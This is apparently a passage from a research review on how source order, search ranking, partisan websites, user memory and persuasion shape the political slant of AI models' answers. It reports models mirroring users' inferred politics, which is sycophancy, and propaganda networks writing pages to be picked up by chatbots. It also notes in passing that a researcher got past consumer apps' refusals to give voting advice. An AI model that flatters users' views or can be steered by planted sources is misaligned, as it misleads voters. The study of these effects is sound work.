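Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, asked seven models to summarise texts that took different views of the same subject. They estimated each text's contribution by how much including it raised the probability that a separate small model gave to the summary. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, the first text contributed 35%. With about four or five texts per question, an even split would give each roughly 22%. Earlier texts also had more influence than later ones in summaries by GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shuffling the texts changes which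 one has this advantage but does not remove it.

The same bias can slant an answer that takes no position. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were closer in meaning to whichever article came first.

How much the order of the texts matters depends on the task. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document on each side of a controversial question. Llama 3.1 70B was only 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when models judged which of two summaries was better, reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs. The first text does not always have the advantage. Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024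 study in which larger models favoured later evidence.

Repeating one side's argument can also sway a model's answer. Naphade showed models either several different documents that opposed their original answer or several paraphrases of one such document. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer in 64% of cases after the different documents and 76% after the paraphrases. The other three models also changed their answers more often after the paraphrases. Starting with one document from each side made answers harder to change and weakened the effect of repetition, though paraphrases sometimes remained more persuasive in the smaller models.

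A model may favour one side's arguments even when it reads both. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, replayed 5,376 debates from Debate.org to Qwen and Llama models. When both debaters took part in the same conversation, the models preferred left-leaning debaters in 61% of the comparisons that included one, and right-leaning debaters in 33%. The original human voters' verdicts varied much less with the debaters' politics, which suggests that the gap isn't simply due to left-leaning debaters arguing better.

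Another experiment separated users' positions from their reasons for holding them. For example, two simulated users might both oppose a tax rise, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. When the position was the same, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept a left-leaning user's argument than a right-leaning user's.

Further training could remove this preference. Elbouanani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia articles and another on matching articles from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. The Wikipedia copy favoured left-leaning users by 13.1 points, while the Grokipedia copy favoured right-leaning users by 1.2 points.

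## Partisan sources in search results

In most experiments so far, researchers chose what the model read. When an assistant searches the web, the model and the search software select the sources, and the user usually sees only the answer and a few links.

### From question to answer

The assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries. Software ranks the matching pages, and the model opens some of them and picks out useful passages. It then combines those passages into an answer and cites some of the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Slant can enter at any of these steps, even if every page is accurate.

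Political drift can start with the search query, because the model decides what to look up. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races daily for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. Two voters who asked different models the same question could therefore get one answer about who was ahead and another about what the candidates wanted.

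The models also relied on different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude rarely cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources.

The next step is ranking. Search software often uses an embedder, a small model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The page closest to the query comes first, and an embedder can place one side's pages closer to a neutrally worded question. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured this with questions that had one liberal and one conservative answer. Their bias score is the conservative share minus the liberal share, so it runs from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). They describe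 the whole system with the equation

R = sE + L + ε

where L is the bias of the model's answers when it has read nothing, E is the bias of the top-ranked documents, and R is the bias of the answers after the model has read one of those documents. The sensitivity, s, shows how strongly a change in ranking affects the answers, and ε covers other effects, such as a document's quality. If s were 0.25, replacing an embedder that scores −0.4 with one that scores +0.4 would raise R by 0.2. That is the same as 10 answers in every 100 changing from liberal to conservative.

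In a test by Kim and colleagues, the top-ranked documents scored an average of −0.43. Llama 3.1 405B scored −0.81 without a document and −0.47 with one, while Gemma 2 9B, which started near the centre, went from −0.14 to −0.25. All six models moved from their baselines towards the documents' average, some to the left and some to the right. Kim and colleagues then retrained the embedder to favour the other side. The retrained embedder could offset the lean of a language model thousands of times its size, although the ranking affected political answers less than answers about famous men and women. A company can therefore change an assistant's political answers by adjusting only its search software, and a neutral ranking won't necessarily produce neutral answers.

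A model can read only pages that are open to it. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models by having them recommend parties to invented voters during Japan's February 2026 general election. When the voters held left-wing views, all five models converged on the Communist Party, although other parties took the same positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's fully open website, which includes its newspaper, *Akahata*. Many of Japan's large newspapers try to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies.

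That explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Grok searched only the web, national newspapers were its main type of source in 48% of answers, so the blocks didn't keep it out. Yet the Grok models shifted the most towards the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall also asked models to label websites as news media or public relations, and the models sometimes labelled party pages as news. That label is hard to call an error for *Akahata*, which publishes signed editorials and ordinary news reports under a newspaper masthead.

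The last step is citation, which determines how much of the process the user can check. In the Japanese test, Grok included links in every answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash could also search the web but included links in only 0.1% of its answers.

### Partisan sites that look like local news

Some political groups publish websites that look like local newspapers. Journalists call these sites "pink slime". In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test in *Politico* of whether chatbots cite them. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. At least one of the partisan sites appeared in 48.2% of the 168 answers, and only one answer identified a site as partisan.

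The percentages for each chatbot correspond to 24 answers apiece.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With so few answers, chance could explain most of the differences between adjacent assistants in the table, though probably not the gap between ChatGPT and Grok. NewsGuard also chose questions involving sites it already knew about, so the overall rate doesn't mean that half of all election answers cite such sites.

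Naming the source doesn't help much if the reader doesn't know who runs it. In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, the local outlet that reported this, has no connection with *The Alaska Independent*. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

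Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, so a search tool with no political preference would probably also find more of their articles. The difference therefore doesn't show that the chatbots preferred the left.

Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes NewsGuard analysts as writing that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The figures support a narrower claim, because they count citations and a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a neutral fact such as a filing deadline. Measuring drift would require comparing answers to the same questions with and without the partisan pages in the search results. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser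 extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

A smaller test by the American broadcaster NPR found something similar a month later. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected. Ten of the sites each promoted a single Democrat. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. All 16 of the *Beacon*'s articles were about McCann. NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites.

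In this case, the slant may have affected the answer as well as the link. McCann may really have published the most detailed plan, but a website devoted to him makes his plan easier to find than his opponent's. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the same network, so such promotion is avoidable.

### Forcing a choice of candidate

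In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models with web search, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, whom to vote for in that year's midterm races. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. In the widely shared result, GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time and Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time.

Those percentages exclude refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts for the main sample of 479 races, with each question asked three times.

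| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT named the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named the Republican in 66% of its own. Local popularity doesn't explain the split. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

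The models also drew on different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's results, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. Grok's results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It sometimes looked up only the Democratic candidate, and it searched more for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

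The main test can't show that the sources produced the recommendations. Each model wrote its own queries and chose its own pages, so a model that already leaned towards one party might have searched for reasons to support it. Parikh suspects that both did. The data would also fit a model with no lean whose search tool happened to return one side's pages.

Turning off search partly separates the two explanations. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races without it. Given the candidates' names, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five, so its lean seems to be mostly part of its baseline. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three, which led Parikh to conclude that its search pattern determines the result.

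That conclusion is less secure for Grok than for GPT. Twenty-seven refusals aren't evidence of which way a model leans, and three choices are too few to tell. In a full run without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, but the prompt now listed the candidates' names and parties, so search wasn't the only thing that had changed. The search results may have given Grok a preference, or they may have made it willing to express one it already had, much as Claude Opus 4 stopped refusing in the MillStone test once it had arguments to read. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see, which might include instructions.

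A cleaner test would be to give both models the same fixed set of pages, then give each model the pages the other had found. If Grok's choices changed with the pages, the sources would be the cause.

The sources Grok reads also seem to depend on the question. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, which overlapped with these tests, Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet. Perhaps it turns to voter guides when a user demands a recommendation and to newspapers when the question is more open.

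OpenAI objected that the study tested a developer API with a prompt that explicitly required a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Both companies' consumer apps refused the question in Convovo's tests, so the percentages don't describe what an ordinary user sees. But other companies build products on the API, and Parikh later used simple workarounds to get recommendations from the consumer apps that largely matched his earlier results. He also argues that the lean could matter in less direct questions, such as which election issues are most important.

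### When the search results include all sides

Even if a search returns articles from across the political spectrum, the model still has to reduce them to a paragraph or two. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) isolate this step with PoliFrameQA, a benchmark of 1,907 questions about American news. Each question comes with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Each article contains enough information to answer the question, so the model never has to leave out a side for lack of material.

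The benchmark concerns informational bias, in which the choice of facts sways the reader even if each fact is true. One question asks how Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump influenced his victory in a 2019 special election. The right-leaning article described Trump's rally for Bishop, while the other two gave more space to an earlier ballot scandal. The model's answer led with the rally, but the question had asked about Trump, so the wording of a question can favour one article before the model selects anything.

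To score answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer each question from each article separately, then broke those answers into about 71,400 single facts. Software marked the facts that appeared on only one side and judged which of those might sway a reader. About 5,200 counted as biased. Let A be the set of facts in the answer a model gives after reading all three articles, U the non-partisan facts in the reference answers, B the biased ones, and Bₖ the biased ones from side *k*. The three measures are

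Coverage = |U ∩ A| / |U|

Bias ratio = |B ∩ A| / |A|

Selective bias for side *k* = |Bₖ ∩ A| / |Bₖ|

Suppose there are 30 non-partisan facts, one biased fact from the left and two from the right. An answer states 20 facts, including 15 of the non-partisan ones and one of the right's biased ones. Its coverage is 50% and its bias ratio is 5%. Its selective bias is 0% for the left and 50% for the right. If it had also included the left's biased fact, the left's score would have been 100%. Articles contain only about one biased fact on average, so the scores for each side are noisy.

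Lai and colleagues tested five models and concluded that they reproduce bias selectively, favouring some sides over others. The evidence that the models reproduce bias is stronger than the evidence that they favour a side. In the full test, Llama 2 7B reproduced 55% to 60% of the biased facts from each side. Excluding GPT-4o mini, which had helped to build the benchmark, the four models reproduced right-leaning biased facts 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than centrist ones, all within the margin of error. The gap between left and centre ranged from −1.3 to +4.1 points. When the researchers generated answers again for 100 of the questions, a side's score varied by up to 7 points between runs, more than any of these gaps. Several newer models were most likely to reproduce centrist biased facts.

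They then tried to reduce the bias. The simplest method added an instruction to be neutral. The strongest, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained the model on pairs of answers to prefer the less biased one. The table shows the results on 500 of the questions.

| Model and method | Coverage | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, neutrality instruction | 43.7% | 6.7% |
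| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, unchanged | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, neutrality instruction | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, DPO | 20.6% | 2.4% |

DPO lowered the bias ratio by about two-thirds for Llama and three-quarters for Qwen, but it also cut coverage of the non-partisan facts by about half for Llama and by more than 60% for Qwen. Lai and colleagues call this "say less, say neutral". A developer who tracked only the bias ratio would count DPO as a success, although users would learn much less about the news. The neutrality instruction reduced Llama's coverage very little, but its benefit was also small.

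Selective bias for each side mostly stayed the same or rose after DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. An answer that repeats as many biased facts as before can have a lower bias ratio only if it contains more facts in total, but Lai and colleagues say the DPO answers contained far fewer. The two measures may average over different sets of answers. Until we know whether they do, the loss of coverage is better evidence of what DPO did than the scores for each side.

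People also disagree about which facts are biased. When five annotators judged 594 facts, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the software agreed with their combined judgments about as closely. The models are much smaller or older than those in the leading assistants of late 2026. Larger versions of the same models repeated more of the biased facts from every side, so greater capability doesn't obviously solve the problem. A real search also rarely returns exactly one article from each side.

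### Propaganda written for chatbots

Some publishers seem to write for the search tool rather than for human readers. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, March 2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was spreading false claims across the web mainly to influence chatbots. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes state-backed outlets more generally as imitating legitimate media, passing their stories through other sites to hide the origin, and writing pages to rank highly in search engines.

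Partisan material can reach an assistant through its training data or through a live search. TIME, citing NewsGuard, reported that chatbots had become more likely to repeat false claims about certain news topics over a year in which they gained web search. The timing suggests that search made the problem worse but doesn't prove it, because companies also changed their models in other ways that year.

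There is less agreement about why the propaganda gets through. NewsGuard and Lawfare emphasise that the networks design their material, in both form and quantity, so that AI systems pick it up. The competing explanation is that when hardly any reliable outlet has covered a subject, a search returns whatever exists, whether or not anyone meant it for a chatbot. On this view, which rests partly on a small preliminary audit, foreign manipulation is a lesser danger than the uneven quality of information online.

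Tests based on a network's own false claims can't easily settle this. In an earlier audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 sites that posed as local news outlets and served Russian interests. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Because a network invents such stories, its own pages may be nearly the only ones on the subject until someone debunks them, so both explanations predict that a chatbot will find the propaganda.

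A better test would compare claims that the network has promoted equally hard but reliable outlets have covered to different degrees. Scarcity would be the better explanation if chatbots repeated the claims only where reliable coverage was thin, and design would be the better explanation if they repeated them even when good reporting was easy to find.

The two can also combine, since a propagandist has good reason to choose subjects that nobody else covers. The *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a domestic example, labelled its pages as news articles in code that software reads but readers don't see. On a subject like a House candidate's plan for affordability, 16 articles could dominate the search results.

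A developer can block a known network's sites, which would help against material designed for chatbots. But if few other sources cover a topic, blocking leaves the assistant with little or nothing to read, and it would have to tell the user that it found no reliable source.

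## Memory and the politics of the person asking

While books and search results bring other people's views into the context, memory brings in the user's own, sometimes months after the user typed them. If those old conversations reveal how someone votes, a Democrat and a Republican may get different answers to the same question, even though neither asked for that.

### How a past conversation becomes context

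Software keeps notes about the user and adds some of them to the context when a new conversation starts. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT first got this feature in April 2024. It saved facts only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful, including things the user mentioned only in passing. A more capable version, released in June 2026, also revises old notes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one.

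ChatGPT may store a user's politics even if she never asked it to remember them. She can read and correct a summary of what it has stored. Removing something takes more effort because, according to OpenAI, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

A remembered opinion also differs from a partisan book because it may come without any arguments. A model that shifts after reading *The Conservative Mind* may be responding to the book's arguments, but a note that the user distrusts environmental regulation may only describe the person who will read the answer. Information about the user has ordinary uses, such as mentioning a tax credit that applies in her state, but it also lets a sycophantic model tailor its answers to her opinions. The model would probably shift towards the side the user is already on. Opposite shifts for Democrats and Republicans could then cancel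 out in the net shift across all users.

Memory can influence an answer even when it has no bearing on the question. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, reports that the software retrieved stored notes even for completely unrelated questions, and that the models gave the notes more weight than the question. The notes also made the answers more approving in tone.

How much a model mirrors a user's politics depends largely on how well its notes reveal the user's views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that gave two models the conversation histories of real users. Having a history did not significantly change how closely the models' answers mirrored the user's politics. But when a model could infer the user's views very accurately from the history, mirroring was a quarter to half a point higher on the rating scale than when it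 could infer nothing. The user's demographic characteristics made no significant difference.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) described an earlier test of ChatGPT's memory that used invented Republican and Democratic users. It reported that most of the suggestions in the answers overlapped, most of all on a question about climate change, but that ChatGPT still adapted its responses to the politics it had inferred. These users had only a few planted opinions, so they are poor stand-ins for a real account with two years of recipes, work emails and arguments about the news.

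### The Princeton audit

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, provides the best evidence from real accounts. It reports an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, the last days before the midterm elections.

Participants answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of questions through their own accounts. The researchers did not share the survey answers with ChatGPT, so any information it had about a participant's politics came from that person's earlier use. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with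 memory off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They were shown all four answers to a question together, in random order, and were not told which ones had used memory. Any constant political lean in the judges would mostly cancel out, because the comparison is between answers to the same person.

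With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a shift that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. An answer with memory and one without it also differed in slant more than two answers without it did, by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect was largest for questions about the news.

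The post says of the second result that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but the figure measures how much memory changes the slant. In one example, a Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in Ohio. The judges rated the answer −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved the answer towards the user's side and made it more balanced. In the other example, a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan. With memory, the answer went from 0 to −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

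The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if memory made no difference. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the post that Tameez (2026) quotes in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*

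An average shift of 0.10 standard deviations is a little under a tenth of a point. It could come from nearly every answer shifting imperceptibly, or from about one in 36 shifting by three points, as in the Michigan example, while the rest stayed the same. These two patterns would affect the people asking very differently.

In surveys cited in the post, between 8% and 40% of American adults, depending on the question's wording, said they had used AI for election information. Even 8% is more than 20 million people. If the shift is equally large for both parties, the answers Democrats and Republicans read would move about 0.2 standard deviations further apart, without favouring either party overall. This might make some voters surer of a choice they had already made. But the audit measured only answers, and a small change in emphasis need not change anyone's opinion or vote.

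These results are preliminary. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) republished the post on 18 November with the same figures, still with a warning that they might change. Turning memory off also doesn't make the user anonymous, because a model can often still access a person's full name and approximate location. If ChatGPT adapts to those too, the audit understates how much answers depend on who is asking. Researchers on a separate MIT project studying the same problem told Hsu in September that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

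### Five ways of treating a user's politics

An ordinary account may contain only a few old clues to the user's politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested what happens when users state their views just before asking a question. The experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. A simulated user spent seven messages on small talk and opinions, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. These users differed only in their politics, on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. For a baseline, other simulated users asked the question with no prior conversation.

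Two models judged whether each answer took a position and rated those that did from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted an answer that described both sides without endorsing either as a refusal.

He calls a system's pattern of answers its speech regime, and distinguishes five. A *fixed-position* system answers most users and tells them all the same thing. An *engager* also answers most users, but its answers depend on their views. An *abstainer* almost never takes a side. A *conditional engager* also refuses most of the time, but its occasional answers vary with the user's views. A *selective abstainer* answers users with some views and refuses users with others.

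| System | Abortion answers refused | Range of average positions across user groups | Regime on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | | Selective abstainer |
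| Gemma 4 | 100% | | Abstainer |

A system's behavior can change with the topic. No system took a fixed position on abortion, though most did on climate change. On Catalan independence, Claude refused users of every view about equally, and DeepSeek shifted to engaging with users.

GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users answers close to "legal in nearly all cases" and strongly conservative users a compromise. Timoneda takes this as a sign that the model doesn't treat the two sides equally. But the two groups shifted its answers by similar amounts from its baseline of 6.79, with strongly liberal users moving them up by 1.6 points and strongly conservative users moving them down by 2.0. Strongly conservative users still got a middling answer because the baseline was on the liberal side.

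Claude Opus 4.8 differed mainly in which users it took a position with. It took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. It did not consistently agree with those conservatives more, since some of the answers favoured legal abortion and others opposed it. The evidence that Claude's position changed with the user is weak. It comes from 65 answers and does not hold up after correcting for how often Claude took a position with each group.

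When Grok 4.3 answered, it took conservative positions with everyone, and the most conservative ones with conservatives. It was also the only system that applied what it had learned about the user to another subject: when the user asked about gun control for the first time at the end of the abortion conversations, Grok's answers followed the user's views on abortion. This is the closest the experiment comes to memory, which applies what a user revealed about one subject to a question about another.

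A model's replies can also vary with the user's politics before it refuses to take a side. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but its replies to the last opinion the user gave before those questions averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Mistral showed the same pattern. An evaluation that scores only the final question would miss this difference.

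Results on the other topics suggest that training has limited political mirroring, and that developers may have intended this. All six systems readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly identical answers to sceptics and to people who accepted the science. Gemma kept to the scientific consensus whenever it answered, but avoided taking a position with sceptics about half the time. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

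Grok was the main exception on climate. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its baseline was 9.64, but its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78. Its answers to users who strongly accepted the evidence averaged 8.35, also below the baseline, so mirroring users' views can't explain all of the drop.

How a model responds to a user's politics can change between releases with little change in its average score. Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. If refusals count as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72, so both look centrist. But among answers that took a side, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users scored 9.2, while Grok 4.3's scored between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives.

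Timoneda found far larger effects than Princeton did, but the tests differ in almost every respect. His users stated their views minutes before the question and insisted on a direct answer. He also used the developers' APIs for the closed models and ran the other three himself, so the results don't show what the consumer apps would do with the same conversation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the systems tested, judged the answers, but the main results hold with either judge alone. A human coder scored within one point of the judges 78% of the time.

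### Drift over many sessions

Memory could in principle have a cumulative effect, with each conversation influencing the next. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) set out to measure this in *BeliefShift*, using a benchmark of 2,400 conversation histories, a quarter of them about politics. Each history follows one user over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user changes her mind because of new evidence. In others she contradicts herself, keeps the same view, or faces conversational pressure without new evidence.

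All of these users are simulated. Trained annotators wrote 40% of the histories and a language model generated the other 60%. The models under test read a session and estimated the user's beliefs, so the scores measure how well a model tracks the user's opinions, not whether its own political answers have drifted.

Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting false ones. GPT-4o was the best at following changes caused by evidence, scoring 0.83 when it could retrieve earlier sessions, but it scored 0.61 on resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 on following changes and 0.81 on resisting drift. Retrieval improved every model's ability to follow real changes but barely affected the drift scores.

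The drift score has a problem, however. Let b be the user's true beliefs after a session and b̂ the model's estimate of them, and write Δ for the change since the previous session. For each session without new evidence, the formula takes

(Δb̂ · Δb) / (‖Δb̂‖ ‖Δb‖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then subtracts the average from 1. If the user's beliefs really haven't changed, Δb is zero, the fraction is zero, and the model gets a perfect 1 however wildly its estimate has moved. The score can fall below 1 only when the annotators recorded some change, and it falls furthest when the model's estimate moves in the same direction as that change. A low score may therefore mean that the model followed the user correctly.

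Another of the benchmark's measures avoids this problem. It is how often a model revises its estimate when there is new evidence, minus how often it does so when there is none. On political histories with retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.68 and GPT-4o, which like Sonnet is long out of date, scored +0.31, so both responded more to evidence than to pressure.

Myakala and colleagues write that assistants are already reinforcing users' beliefs in this way, "measurably and consistently". Their benchmark can't show that, because the histories are fixed before the model reads them and nothing the model writes can influence the user.

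### What slanted answers do to users

Experiments with people leave little doubt that a chatbot can change political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

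Some of the change in people's views after talking with a chatbot lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain and found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 2025). Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that discussing conspiracy theories with a chatbot reduced believers' belief in them by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. More recent work by Schoenegger and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), found that chatbots often changed more minds in political debates than professional debaters who had a financial incentive to win.

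In most of these experiments, the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and the largest effects came from arguing against what people already thought. Memory has a milder effect, mostly in the opposite direction, because it tilts answers towards the user's existing side. The DeliberationBench chats, in which the models had no such instructions, are closer to ordinary use, and they didn't bring the parties closer together.

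A chatbot that agrees with people may change fewer minds than one that argues. In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed an issue with a chatbot. When the chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% when it reinforced their view and 31% when it was balanced. With fewer than 30 people in each group, only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Counting changed opinions may also miss the most likely effect of agreement, which is to make people more certain of what they already think.

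Users may not notice that an answer has adapted to them. In a multi-session experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot with memory as no more or less competent or appropriate than one without it, and they did not regret sharing information with it any more than with the other. When people do react to agreement, they seem to like it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which users preferred conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values.

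Together, these effects could form a loop. The assistant learns the user's politics and tilts its answers that way, the user becomes more committed and says so, and the assistant remembers this and tilts its next answers further. Myakala and colleagues diagram such a loop, but it is a hypothesis. The Princeton audit is evidence that the user's politics affect the answers, and the persuasion experiments are evidence that the answers affect the user's opinions, though mainly for chatbots that argue for a side. No study of real users appears to have observed the whole loop. That would require following the same people for months, with memory switched off for a random half, and recording both their opinions and the answers they received.

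## Why reading changes the answer

Suppose a model starts opposing a higher minimum wage after reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. It may have found a good argument in the book. It may also have treated the book as a clue about the user's politics, since people who ask for a summary of Kirk are more likely than most to be conservative. Developers also first train language models to continue any text in the voice of that text, so after 80,000 words of Kirk, the most likely next words may be ones he would have written. Or the model may just give extra weight to whatever is most recent or prominent in its context.

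More than one of these could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

| If the model mainly... | Hiding the passages about a topic should... | Text without political arguments should... | Unrelated messages after the reading should... |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses new information | remove most of the shift | have no effect | make little difference |
| guesses the user's politics | make little difference | have an effect if it hints at who is asking | make little difference unless they reveal more about the user |
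| continues the text's voice | make little difference | have an effect if it evokes a partisan speaker | weaken the shift as other voices fill the context |
| follows recent or prominent text | make little difference if the rest is equally one-sided | have an effect if a political name or theme stands out | weaken the shift quickly |

### Hiding the relevant sentences

Geng and colleagues tested the first explanation on six of their texts, three from each side, and ten policy topics. They used an embedder to find the sentences in each text closest in meaning to each topic. In one version, they replaced the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with a placeholder. In another, the model read only those sentences. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

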